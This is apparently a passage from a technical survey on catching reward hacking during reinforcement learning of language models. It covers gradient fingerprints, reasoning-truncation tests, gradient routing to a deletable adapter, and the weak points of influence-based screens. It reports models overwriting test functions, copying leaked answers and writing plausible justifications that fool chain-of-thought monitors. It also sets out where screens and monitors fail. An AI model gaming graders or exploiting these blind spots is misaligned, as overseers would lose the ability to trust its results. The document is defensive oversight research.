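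Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. This experiment trained fewer weight matrices than the one on activations, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the model evidently learned the behaviour through other directions in its weights. An overseer who finds a harmful direction in a model's activations therefore can't assume that blocking gradients along it will prevent the harm.

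Nadaf also tried the opposite rule, keeping only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, much as TDGA does. Although this subspace was associated with misalignment, the rate fell to 11.5%. The model's score on the narrow task also fell, from 0.90 to 0.51. Confining updates to a few directions can therefore weaken a bad behaviour even when the directions are the wrong ones, apparently because the model learns less of everything. No one has yet tested TDGA against random subspaces of the same size, so its results could partly have the same explanation.

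## Recognising reward hacking from the gradients themselves

The screens described so far need a trusted objective or a clean training run. An overseer without either could still check whether a rollout's gradient looks like the gradient of a hack. This only works if the gradients of hacks resemble one another and differ from those of legitimate solutions.

### Why hacks might have similar gradients

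A flaw in a grader often applies to many tasks, so the same trick can earn a reward on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer and 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one.

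This pattern disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. With shared parameters, training on problems that accept a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on problems that reject it makes it less likely. Results with a fully shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% between runs, and the learning rate affected whether hacking rose or fell overall. But more sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training was stable. The hacks most likely to spread may therefore also be the ones with the most similar gradients, while a one-off exploit would have no similar gradients to be grouped with.

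A group of similar gradients still needs a label, and the training data can't supply it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same grader. In the first, every response the grader accepts is correct, while in the second, some accepted responses are hacks. Training never uses the true answers, so with the same random seed both cases produce identical responses, rewards and gradients. A detector that uses only these must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as knowledge of the task or a few responses that somebody has checked.

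### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT, short for "gradient fingerprint", is the method of Wang, Pham and colleagues whose use of adapters and random projection came up earlier. It needs only a few checked responses:

1. Sample responses from a checkpoint of the model.
2. Compute the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the adapters, compress it and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
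3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, which places two centres so that the average squared distance from a fingerprint to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
4. Have an expert inspect the 16 responses nearest each centre, and label the cluster with fewer honest responses as hacking.

In the experiments, a language model, GPT-5.3, played the expert. It saw the prompts and responses but did not know what the loophole was.

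Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1. If $d_h$ and $d_c$ are the squared distances from its fingerprint $f$ to the hacking centre $\mu_h$ and the clean centre $\mu_c$, the score is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_c}},$$

which is above one half when the hacking centre is closer. Expanding the squares gives

$$d_c - d_h = 2 f \cdot (\mu_h - \mu_c) + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_h \rVert^2.$$

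The last two terms are the same for every response, so GRIFT takes the dot product of each gradient with a single direction and applies a threshold. This is close to using a contrast-pair reference, except that the direction comes from the policy's own rollouts instead of written examples.

The fingerprint leaves out the advantage, so it describes what the model would learn if the response were made more likely, whether or not the update will do that. An overseer should check the advantage before acting on the score. If a rollout looks like a hack and has a negative advantage, the update already discourages it, and dropping the rollout would remove a useful training signal.

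### How well the fingerprints detect hacks

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared GRIFT with two detectors that don't use gradients. One is a chain-of-thought monitor, a separate language model that reads the written reasoning and judges whether it shows cheating. The other is TRACE (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*), which is based on the idea that hacking usually takes less work than solving the task.

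TRACE cuts a response's reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. A model that solves the problem honestly usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, whereas one that has copied a leaked answer can get it almost from the start. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, so it needs no labels, but it assumes that the original model didn't hack. It also can't score a response with no written reasoning.

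The tests covered three loopholes. In mathematics, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In coding, the prompt contained a solution, along with an instruction not to cheat and to admit any use of the hint. In logic, the model could guess among a few multiple-choice answers. For mathematics and coding, the researchers repeated each problem with a wrong hint and counted a response as a hack if the model then failed. For logic, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

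The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags).

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Mathematics, early in training | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The monitor did so badly on code because the models wrote plausible justifications for solutions they had copied. Wang, Joshi and colleagues had found the same in their coding tests, where F1 scores were about 0.6 for TRACE and under 0.1 for the monitor.

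The comparison somewhat favours GRIFT, because it uses 32 inspected examples and the other two methods use none. Even a poor detector can also get a high F1 score when hacks are common. By step 300 of the coding run, 81% of responses were hacks, so flagging every response would give an F1 score of about 90% if hacks are the class to be detected. The gaps between methods are therefore more informative than the scores.

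The clean cluster also contained many hacks. On code, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the responses it inspected from this cluster to be honest, but by the wrong-hint test only 55% to 59% of the cluster was honest, compared with about 9% of the hacking cluster. The inspection correctly identified the worse cluster, but an overseer who trained on the clean one would still reinforce the hacks in it.

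### When one kind of response dominates

GRIFT fails once hacks make up more than about 90% of responses. In the mathematics run, hacks reached 92% at step 20, and the F1 score fell to 16%. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this to K-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses are hacks, and the average hack fingerprint lies at a distance $D$ from the average honest one. Separating the two groups reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by

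$$p(1-p)\,D^2.$$

This is $0.25D^2$ for an even mix but only about $0.07D^2$ when 92% are hacks. K-means can then do better by splitting the responses by some other difference, such as algebra versus geometry.

Wang, Pham and colleagues consider the failure unimportant in practice, because an overseer wants to catch hacking before it dominates. But the formula is symmetric, so rare hacks are just as hard to find as rare honest responses. When one response in a thousand is a hack, the reduction is about $0.001D^2$, and K-means will almost certainly split the data by something else. Even at the first mathematics checkpoint they tested, about 30% of the labelled responses were hacks. GRIFT may therefore detect hacking early in a training run but still miss a new exploit when it first appears.

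Using more clusters doesn't reliably help. In the logic run, a third group appeared by step 25 and the two-cluster method got worse. On mathematics, however, the F1 score fell from 75% to 63% when four clusters were used instead of two.

### Fine-tuning on the responses that pass

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data, though they didn't filter updates during reinforcement learning. They stopped reinforcement learning early, before hacking became dominant, and sampled new responses from that checkpoint. They kept the responses with correct final answers, removed those GRIFT identified as hacks, and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, not counting answers that depended on the loophole.

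| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Early checkpoint, before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

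Stopping early accounts for about four fifths of the rise from 5.7% to 37.1% in mathematics. Among the fine-tuned models, GRIFT beat random selection by about 5 points in mathematics and 7 in coding. It beat TRACE in mathematics by nine of the 440 test problems, which could easily be chance. The coding result is more convincing, because the other two selection methods made the model worse than the checkpoint it started from.

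Filtering a fixed set of responses is also easier than filtering during reinforcement learning. The model generated the responses before the filter influenced it, so it could not drift toward hacks that GRIFT misses. During reinforcement learning, the fingerprints would also change with the policy, so the overseer would have to repeat the clustering and inspection.

Moya and colleagues did correct live updates, using checked responses instead of fingerprints. At each step, their method estimates the gradient that would make the audited hacks more likely, removes its component along the reward gradient, and subtracts the remainder from the update. To first order, the reward rises as fast as before, so any probability that the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers. They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules, with a grader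 that checked only the last two digits. The model gave 2.2% correct answers with GRPO alone and 95.2% with the correction, which used audits of a random quarter of the accepted responses. However, the task was simple, every prompt contained the same kind of misleading hint, and the model had already practised the correct answers.

### Routing suspicious gradients to removable parameters

Even an imperfect hack detector can be useful if the overseer does something gentler than dropping what it flags. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parameters learn from which data. For a network with separate modules, the update to module $k$ becomes

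$$\sum_i m_{ik}\, g_{ik},$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the part of example $i$'s gradient that belongs to module $k$, and $m_{ik}$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Setting $m_{ik}$ to zero prevents the example from changing that module. A developer can send suspected hacks to one module, the quarantine, and delete it after training.

The quarantine may also capture hacks that nobody flagged, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the quarantine has learned a feature from flagged examples, the feature also helps to predict similar unflagged ones, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. In one experiment, they trained a language model so that only one dimension of its internal state could learn to predict the word "California". That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words to it.

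*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applied routing to reward hacking during live training. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model. Unflagged rollouts update both, while flagged rollouts update only one, the quarantine adapter, with double weight. GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's average reward. In the earlier group with one successful cheat and seven honest failures, that average becomes zero once a monitor flags the cheat. The failures then have zero advantage, so training no longer discourages honest attempts.

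They tested GRAFT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to write arithmetic expressions and also return the code that tested them. The model could cheat by replacing the test, removing one of its constraints or changing the problem, but the monitor detected only replaced tests. With a penalty for flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing tests and removed that constraint in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were active. Deleting the quarantine adapter cut all hacking to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without gradient routing, deleting an adapter left hacking at about 22%.

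Absorption may not be the reason. In this experiment, the other hacks never became common during training, apparently because the model was already earning its reward by replacing tests. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. GRAFT can also delete useful skills along with the hacks, and if every rollout becomes a hack, training has no honest solutions left to reinforce.

### A hacking direction from written examples

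GRAFT relies on a monitor to flag hacks. A small experiment that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work tested whether a direction computed from pairs of examples could replace the monitor. Each pair had a cheating solution and a clean solution to the same programming problem. This direction, the hacking vector, was the average difference between the two in the model's activations or gradients. In gradient space, it is the contrast-pair reference with its sign reversed.

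The researcher trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentions the grader's function, `run_tests()`, and a solution can define its own function of that name to replace the real one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes experiments in a later version of this environment, with 256 responses per step and ten random seeds. The researcher's smaller experiment ran on one graphics card with about 32 responses per step. To save time, the researcher added four ready-made hacks to each batch for the first 30 steps.

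Routing reduced hacking even when the vector was unrelated to hacking. Without routing, the model hacked in 32% of test responses. With the hacking vector, it hacked in none after the researcher removed the quarantine adapter. A vector built from text about vampires and werewolves also cut hacking to zero, and a random direction cut it to 9%.

The ready-made hacks caused this because they were *off-policy*, meaning that the model being trained had not written them, whereas it had written all the honest solutions. Text from another source differs from a model's own writing in many ways, so almost any meaningful direction could separate the two, and the router had learned nothing specific to cheating. Adding an equal number of ready-made honest solutions would have made this shortcut less useful.

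The researcher then repeated the test with responses the model itself had written around the time it began to hack. This time they used $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because routing honest responses to the quarantine would waste them. The table shows the scores for several vectors, including one computed from the true labels of the model's responses.

| Where the vector was measured | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires and werewolves |
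|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations between layers | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Activations inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No vector computed without labels exceeded 0.5. With weight gradients, the hand-written pairs did worse than the vampires, and even the model's own pairs did only slightly better. An overseer who compared the hacking vector only with a random direction could have missed this.

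The researcher also tried using the pairs to initialise the adapters, without a router. The quarantine adapter started in the hacking direction, and the adapter meant for deployment started in the opposite direction. If absorption works, the quarantine adapter should learn hacks more easily from this start. The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters active, and removing the quarantine adapter lowered this to 0.195, a drop of about 63%. Without the quarantine adapter, the model solved 17% of problems.

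A control with the two directions swapped did only slightly worse on both measures. Its deployed model hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of problems. Most of the low hacking rate may therefore come from splitting the adapter and deleting half of it, regardless of which way the two halves initially pointed.

Internal signals can still be useful on LeetCode loopholes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that rescaling advantages with a shortcut signal from a model's representations substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and recovered their coding performance. Rescaling may tolerate an imprecise signal better than a router does, because a wrong score changes the size of an update but doesn't send it to parameters that the developer will delete.

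### Why the two results differ

GRIFT and the contrast vectors differ most obviously in their use of labels. GRIFT finds its direction in the policy's own rollouts and checks 32 of them, whereas the contrast vectors came from written examples and used no labelled rollouts. But labels cannot explain the whole gap, because even the vector computed from true labels scored only 0.57 on weight gradients.

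The scores are hard to compare because precision depends on how common hacks are. The contrast vectors were tested on responses from when hacking had just begun, while hacks were already common at the start of the GRIFT tests. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 20% of honest responses. If half of all responses are hacks, its precision, F1 and $F_{0.5}$ are all 0.80. If only 5% are hacks, the same detector's precision falls to 0.17 and its $F_{0.5}$ to 0.21.

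The hacks were different too. A model that works backwards from a leaked answer may produce an unusual gradient throughout its reasoning. Redefining `run_tests()` takes only a few lines, whose gradient can be hard to detect in the sum over a long program. A text search can easily find that hack without gradients, but a similarly short exploit in an unfamiliar form could be hard to find by either method.

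The gradients also came from different text. GRIFT uses responses the policy has just written, scaled to equal length. Hand-written solutions may contain tokens the policy would rarely choose, and unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients, so a vector built from such solutions can partly measure how unfamiliar the text is. This would fit the better gradient score for pairs the model wrote itself, 0.44 against 0.19.

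Finally, the LeetCode experiment included an unrelated vector as a control, and GRIFT had no equivalent test. But Wang, Pham and colleagues found that, early in the mathematics run, clustering by gradients gave an F1 score of 77%, compared with 65% for internal activations and 58% for text embeddings. Hacks and honest responses also had similar lengths. Both findings make it less likely that a simple difference in the text explains GRIFT's results.

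Problem difficulty remains a possible confound because the wrong-hint test makes the labels depend on it. A response counts as honest only if the model can also solve the problem when the hint is wrong, and this happens more often on easy problems. GRIFT's two clusters could therefore partly separate easy problems from hard ones. Comparing honest and hacking responses to the same problem would hold difficulty constant and show how much of the 80% remains.

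## Checking that the attribution is right

GRIFT's scores may partly reflect how hard each problem is, and any gradient screen can do well on a test for a similarly wrong reason. A screen is based on the causal claim that applying a rollout's update would change some behaviour. The most direct test is to remove the rollouts that a method flags, train again, and compare the result with that of removing an equal number at random. This takes a lot of compute, because each test requires at least one extra training run.

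### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal built a set of tests called BehaviorTrace around the planted nonsense word described earlier. Nautiyal first used ten supervised examples to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 for containing QZXBT. Nautiyal trained three models this way, changing only the random seed. On 20 new prompts containing frobnitz, the models answered with QZXBT 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

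Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining in a closely matched setup, where the bonus lasted for the whole run. Leaving out the boosted rollouts made QZXBT less common in all three runs, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing. A drop of 15 points is only three answers out of 20, but leaving out the boosted rollouts had more effect than random removal in every run. In the first run, the model still gave QZXBT on about 65% of prompts, because the supervised examples had already taught much of the habit. The boosted rollouts taught the rest, so a working attribution method should find them.

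### Ranking by gradient size alone

The first test gave every rollout in a training step the same score, computed from the step's gradient. Each method then selected as many rollouts as had earned the bonus. The table shows what share of the selected rollouts had earned it.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
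| TRAK-style estimator | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

TRAK is an attribution method that compresses gradients and rescales them so that directions common to many examples count for less. Ranking the steps by gradient length, which uses no information about the behaviour, beat TRAK, the cosine and TracIn in two of the three runs, although all three methods looked successful compared with chance. TRAK scored more than four times chance.

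GRPO's normalization explains this. Suppose one rollout in a group of four earns the bonus of 8 and the others earn nothing. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46, so the advantages are 1.73 for the boosted rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 0.8 would give the same advantages. A group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to the gradient. The length of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards, and the planted bonus made them unequal. Using the cosine instead of the dot product didn't help, presumably because a step with no gradient scores zero either way.

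All these methods had learned to tell steps with training signal from steps without it. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps in which the model was learning, every method, including random selection, scored within about 3 points of chance. The low ceiling on step-level scores described earlier made some of this failure unavoidable. An overseer should calculate this ceiling before running a test, because otherwise a poor result may not be evidence against the method.

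A real exploit could create the same illusion. If a grader has a loophole, hacking may be the main reason rewards differ within a group, in which case long gradients will coincide with hacking. A screen based on gradient length will then appear to detect hacks until honest successes also produce unequal rewards.

### Fluent text mistaken for the behaviour

Nautiyal also scored individual rollouts, using new responses sampled from each model after 100 steps of GRPO. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a method ranks a response containing QZXBT above a response from the same group that doesn't contain it. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

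A simple baseline used no gradients and ranked responses by fluency, the average log-probability that the model gave to each token. No gradient method beat fluency on the same set of responses. In the third run, fluency and gradient size both had an AUC of 0.72, and the cosine scores had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.67. On samples from the other two models, fluency reached about 0.8, while the gradient methods ranged from 0.49 to 0.73.

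By this point in training, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without the word had become unusual for the model, so their tokens had lower probability. The labels "contains the behaviour" and "is typical of this model" therefore nearly coincided, and any score that varies with how typical the text is will predict both. Gradient scores easily vary in this way, because the gradient of a token's log-probability depends on how likely the token was. Consistent with this explanation, fluency was least informative for the model with the lowest share of QZXBT. The LeetCode experiment had the reverse problem, because its ready-made hacks were the unusual text.

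### Verdicts that change from run to run

Nautiyal then used a linear regression within each group to remove the part of each score that fluency could predict. To measure the gradient's direction, Nautiyal subtracted the group's average gradient and took the cosine with the two-sentence target described earlier. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Run | Direction | Size alone |
|---|---|---|
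| 1 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| 2 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |

The first model's results alone suggest that size identifies the behaviour and direction doesn't, while the second's alone suggest the opposite. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would count as successful if it clearly beat both chance and size, which it didn't do in any of the three runs.

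Even without retraining, the result changed when Nautiyal sampled a fresh set of responses from the second model. The AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, with an interval that included chance. The confidence intervals left out variation between sets of responses and between training runs, because they came from resampling groups within one set of responses.

This is a serious problem for much of the evidence about gradient screens, because a narrow interval from one model can look conclusive. It also affects an overseer who tunes a threshold on one batch of rollouts and uses it on the next.

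### A target from the wrong context

In the clearest positive result, described earlier, the gradient of the nonsense word's own tokens matched a target built from the word in real responses. When Nautiyal built a target by placing the same word, QZXBT, at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

The factorisation behind the ghost dot product shows how this can happen. One of its two factors is $a \cdot a'$, the dot product of the layer's inputs in the two texts, and those inputs depend on everything before the token. If the contexts differ enough, $a \cdot a'$ can be close to zero or negative, and a reference for the right behaviour will then fail to detect it or even give it a score with the wrong sign. This may partly explain why hand-written contrast pairs did so badly on the LeetCode loophole.

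The token-level result is tentative evidence that scoring short spans of a rollout could work. QZXBT is a single token, and the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, which may make the token's gradient unusually easy to recognize.

BehaviorTrace is also limited to one small model, one algorithm and one planted word that a text search would find immediately. Only the cosine method received the full test on individual rollouts, at a single point in training. That test measured whether a score picks out responses containing the word, which isn't quite the same as whether dropping those responses would weaken the habit, so a method could measure each response's effect correctly and still do badly. But the confounds don't depend on the word being artificial, and there is little reason to trust a screen on harder cases if it cannot beat gradient size and fluency on this one.

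### Filtering supervised data and retraining

Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, ran the removal test on a larger model and more natural behaviours, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

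For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. The methods included a language model that read each example, a classifier on the model's activations (a probe), and EK-FAC, a gradient method that also approximates the curvature of the training loss. On most behaviours, no method beat random removal. For example, removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The exception was refusing harmful requests, where the language model and the probe worked best.

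One apparent success was a failed training run. Removing the examples that the probe had picked for references to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also resembled the original model on every other behaviour and had hardly learned to act as an assistant. Checking only the target behaviour would have made the attribution look good.

The methods might have been broken, so Rosser and Lee also tested them on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove half the data.

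| Removal method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The gradient method was the weakest, and with about 800 answers per model, its advantage over random removal could easily be chance. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Counting the bad examples a filter catches is therefore a poor substitute for retraining, because the ones it misses may matter more.

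Most of the methods worked on the known case, so the failure on ordinary behaviours must have another explanation. Rosser and Lee think that many of these behaviours were already in the model as parts of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced all of them to some degree, except refusal. Alternatively, the model may learn them a little at a time, from features spread over thousands of examples. In both cases, there is no small set of responsible examples to remove.

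One reader of the study thought that its title suggested a broader conclusion about data filtering, and the researchers agreed that the results don't apply to pretraining. Another pointed out that mid-training had already included data much like the fine-tuning set. The researchers had partly addressed this by repeating two of the removals on the model as it was before mid-training, where filtering worked somewhat better.

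The most specific objection was to Rosser and Lee's finding that stripping bold markers from training documents did not reduce the model's use of bold. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that stripping them did reduce it when applied to the right documents and not only the coding problems. The model in the replication already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. The bold result is therefore uncertain, but it is separate from the comparison with random removal.

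Reward hacking may be easier to remove than an assistant's general manner, because hacks are rewarded in particular rollouts. But if ordinary training on difficult tasks also strengthens a general tendency to look for shortcuts, dropping the rollouts that contain hacks will leave that tendency in place.

### How later training changes an update's effect

Even without confounds, an influence score can poorly predict the effect of retraining. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) attribute this to assumptions that large networks violate, including that the loss is convex and that the retrained model stays close to the original. They also found that a few training steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes, so the scores can be useful for small changes. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language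 Models?* (2024) reports that the scores performed poorly in most settings.

Curvature is one reason. Suppose a rollout moves the parameters by $\eta g_i$. Later steps start from a slightly different place, so their gradients differ too. After $K$ more steps of plain gradient ascent, the displacement is approximately

$$\delta_K = (I + \eta H_K) \cdots (I + \eta H_1)\, \eta g_i,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective at step $t$. A plain dot product leaves out all the factors in brackets.

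In the toy example from the first section, the rollout's gradient was $(3, -2)$ and the reference was $(1, 2)$, so the score was $3 - 4 = -1$. Suppose each later step shrinks the displacement in the first parameter by 1% and in the second by half, because the objective curves sharply along the second. After ten steps, about 90% of the first displacement remains but only 0.1% of the second. If the reference hasn't changed, the score is now about $2.7 - 0.004 \approx 2.7$. The rollout that looked harmful now looks helpful because later training undid nearly all of the harmful displacement and kept most of the helpful one.

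*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some records in a simulated lunar landing task looked harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Their method follows each record's effect through later updates. To test it, they removed sets of records from two rounds of training on simulated robots, retrained with newly collected rollouts, and compared the actual effects with the predictions. On the two robots, the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, and 0.19 and 0.22 for the new method. These correlations are all low, but training with a filter based on the new method still took 43% fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary PPO. Scores can improve training a lot even when they predict the effects of particular removals badly, so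 a gain in performance is not enough to validate a screen for oversight.

Forecasting over a few steps is much easier. On small digit classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that prediction errors grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. Once they accounted for the optimizer, their predictions ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly when very little training remained. A screen that forecasts only the next step is therefore most likely to be right about that step, but it can still be wrong about the finished model.

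### Why influences do not add up

A screen usually drops many rollouts at once, and the combined effect can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding second-order terms. If rollout $i$ moves the parameters by $\delta_i$, the change in the trusted objective is about

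$$\sum_i r \cdot \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \delta_i^\top H_f\, \delta_j,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that objective. The terms with $i \neq j$ describe how two rollouts act together, and adding up individual scores omits them.

Suppose $n$ rollouts are near-duplicates, each with a first-order gain of 1 and its own second-order term of −0.1. Together they change the objective by $n - 0.1n^2$. One rollout gives a gain of 0.9. Five give 2.5, less than the 4.5 you would get by adding their separate gains, and ten give no gain.

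Heo and colleagues found that their correction matched the effects of retraining much better on six combinations of dataset and model. They also used it to select fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B, where choosing examples by ordinary influence scores had done worse than choosing at random. Their method did best on five of seven tasks.

Redundancy can also hide harm. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing one example from a cluster may change almost nothing, while removing the whole cluster changes a lot. If ten rollouts use the same hack, the policy may learn it almost as well from nine, so testing them one at a time would make all ten look harmless. The paper also found that the summed scores usually underestimated a group's effect but still tracked it fairly consistently. Summed scores may therefore be more reliable for ranking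 groups than for estimating how much harm a group does.

### When a rollout changes later rollouts

In reinforcement learning, an update also changes what data the policy collects next. Suppose one update makes a coding agent slightly more likely to list the files in a certain folder, which is harmless in itself. In a later round, the agent finds the grader's expected answers there, and training reinforces reading them. Removing the rollout behind the first update and replaying the rest of the recorded data would miss this effect, because the recorded data already contains the discovery.

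Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, splits a rollout's influence into two parts:

$$\text{influence} = \mathbb{E}[\text{influence under replay}] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c).$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which its probability changes as the rollout gets more weight, and $F(c)$ is the value of the final model after training on it. Rege proves that the first term can be negative while the full influence is positive, so replay can make a helpful rollout look harmful. In general, no amount of replaying can reveal the second term.

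The problem is easier if the model affects later data only through its own actions, as when an agent answers a fixed set of prompts. The overseer can then estimate the second term by reweighting recorded rollouts by how likely the altered policy would be to produce them. But reweighting cannot reveal a hack that never appears in the recorded data.

Liu, Tang and colleagues found that the effect through later data was small in their robot tests, where including it changed the correlations by no more than 0.001. Rege proves that the gap between replay and real retraining shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. A new exploit starts with a probability close to 0, so the proof doesn't cover the case an overseer worries about most. Hu and colleagues avoid the issue in their retraining tests by stopping after a single round, before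 the next data collection. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

### Influence as a distribution

Random choices during training add another difficulty. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of two examples. An example scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. *f-INE* therefore treats influence as a statistical test of whether models trained with and without an example differ by more than random variation would explain. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly argues that a dataset determines a distribution over trained models rather than a single model.

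The average of that distribution can hide rare, large effects that an overseer needs to know about. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1%, but only one time in ten. Both have the same average effect. If we were measuring a dangerous behaviour instead of accuracy, the rare large effect would probably matter more, and a test with three seeds would miss it 73% of the time.

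Measuring such effects directly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 to check the influence of 50 examples on the smallest version of GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing. The estimates from LoGRA, an existing attribution method, had a correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects. Nobody could do this much retraining for every rollout in a large reinforcement learning run, so an overseer has to test groups of rollouts at a few points in training.

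### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose the tests go well, and a screen catches 80% of hacks while wrongly flagging 10% of clean rollouts. If 2% of a batch of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, the screen removes 16 of the 20 hacks and 98 of the 980 clean rollouts. Training then uses the remaining 886 rollouts, 4 of which are hacks.

The screen has cut the hacks' share from 2% to about 0.45% while removing a tenth of the clean data. Removing 114 rollouts at random would have caught only two or three hacks, so the screen is useful. But only 14% of the rollouts it removed were hacks, and this figure depends heavily on how common hacks are.

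| Hacks per 1,000 rollouts | Hacks removed | Clean rollouts removed | Hacks left | Hacks among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
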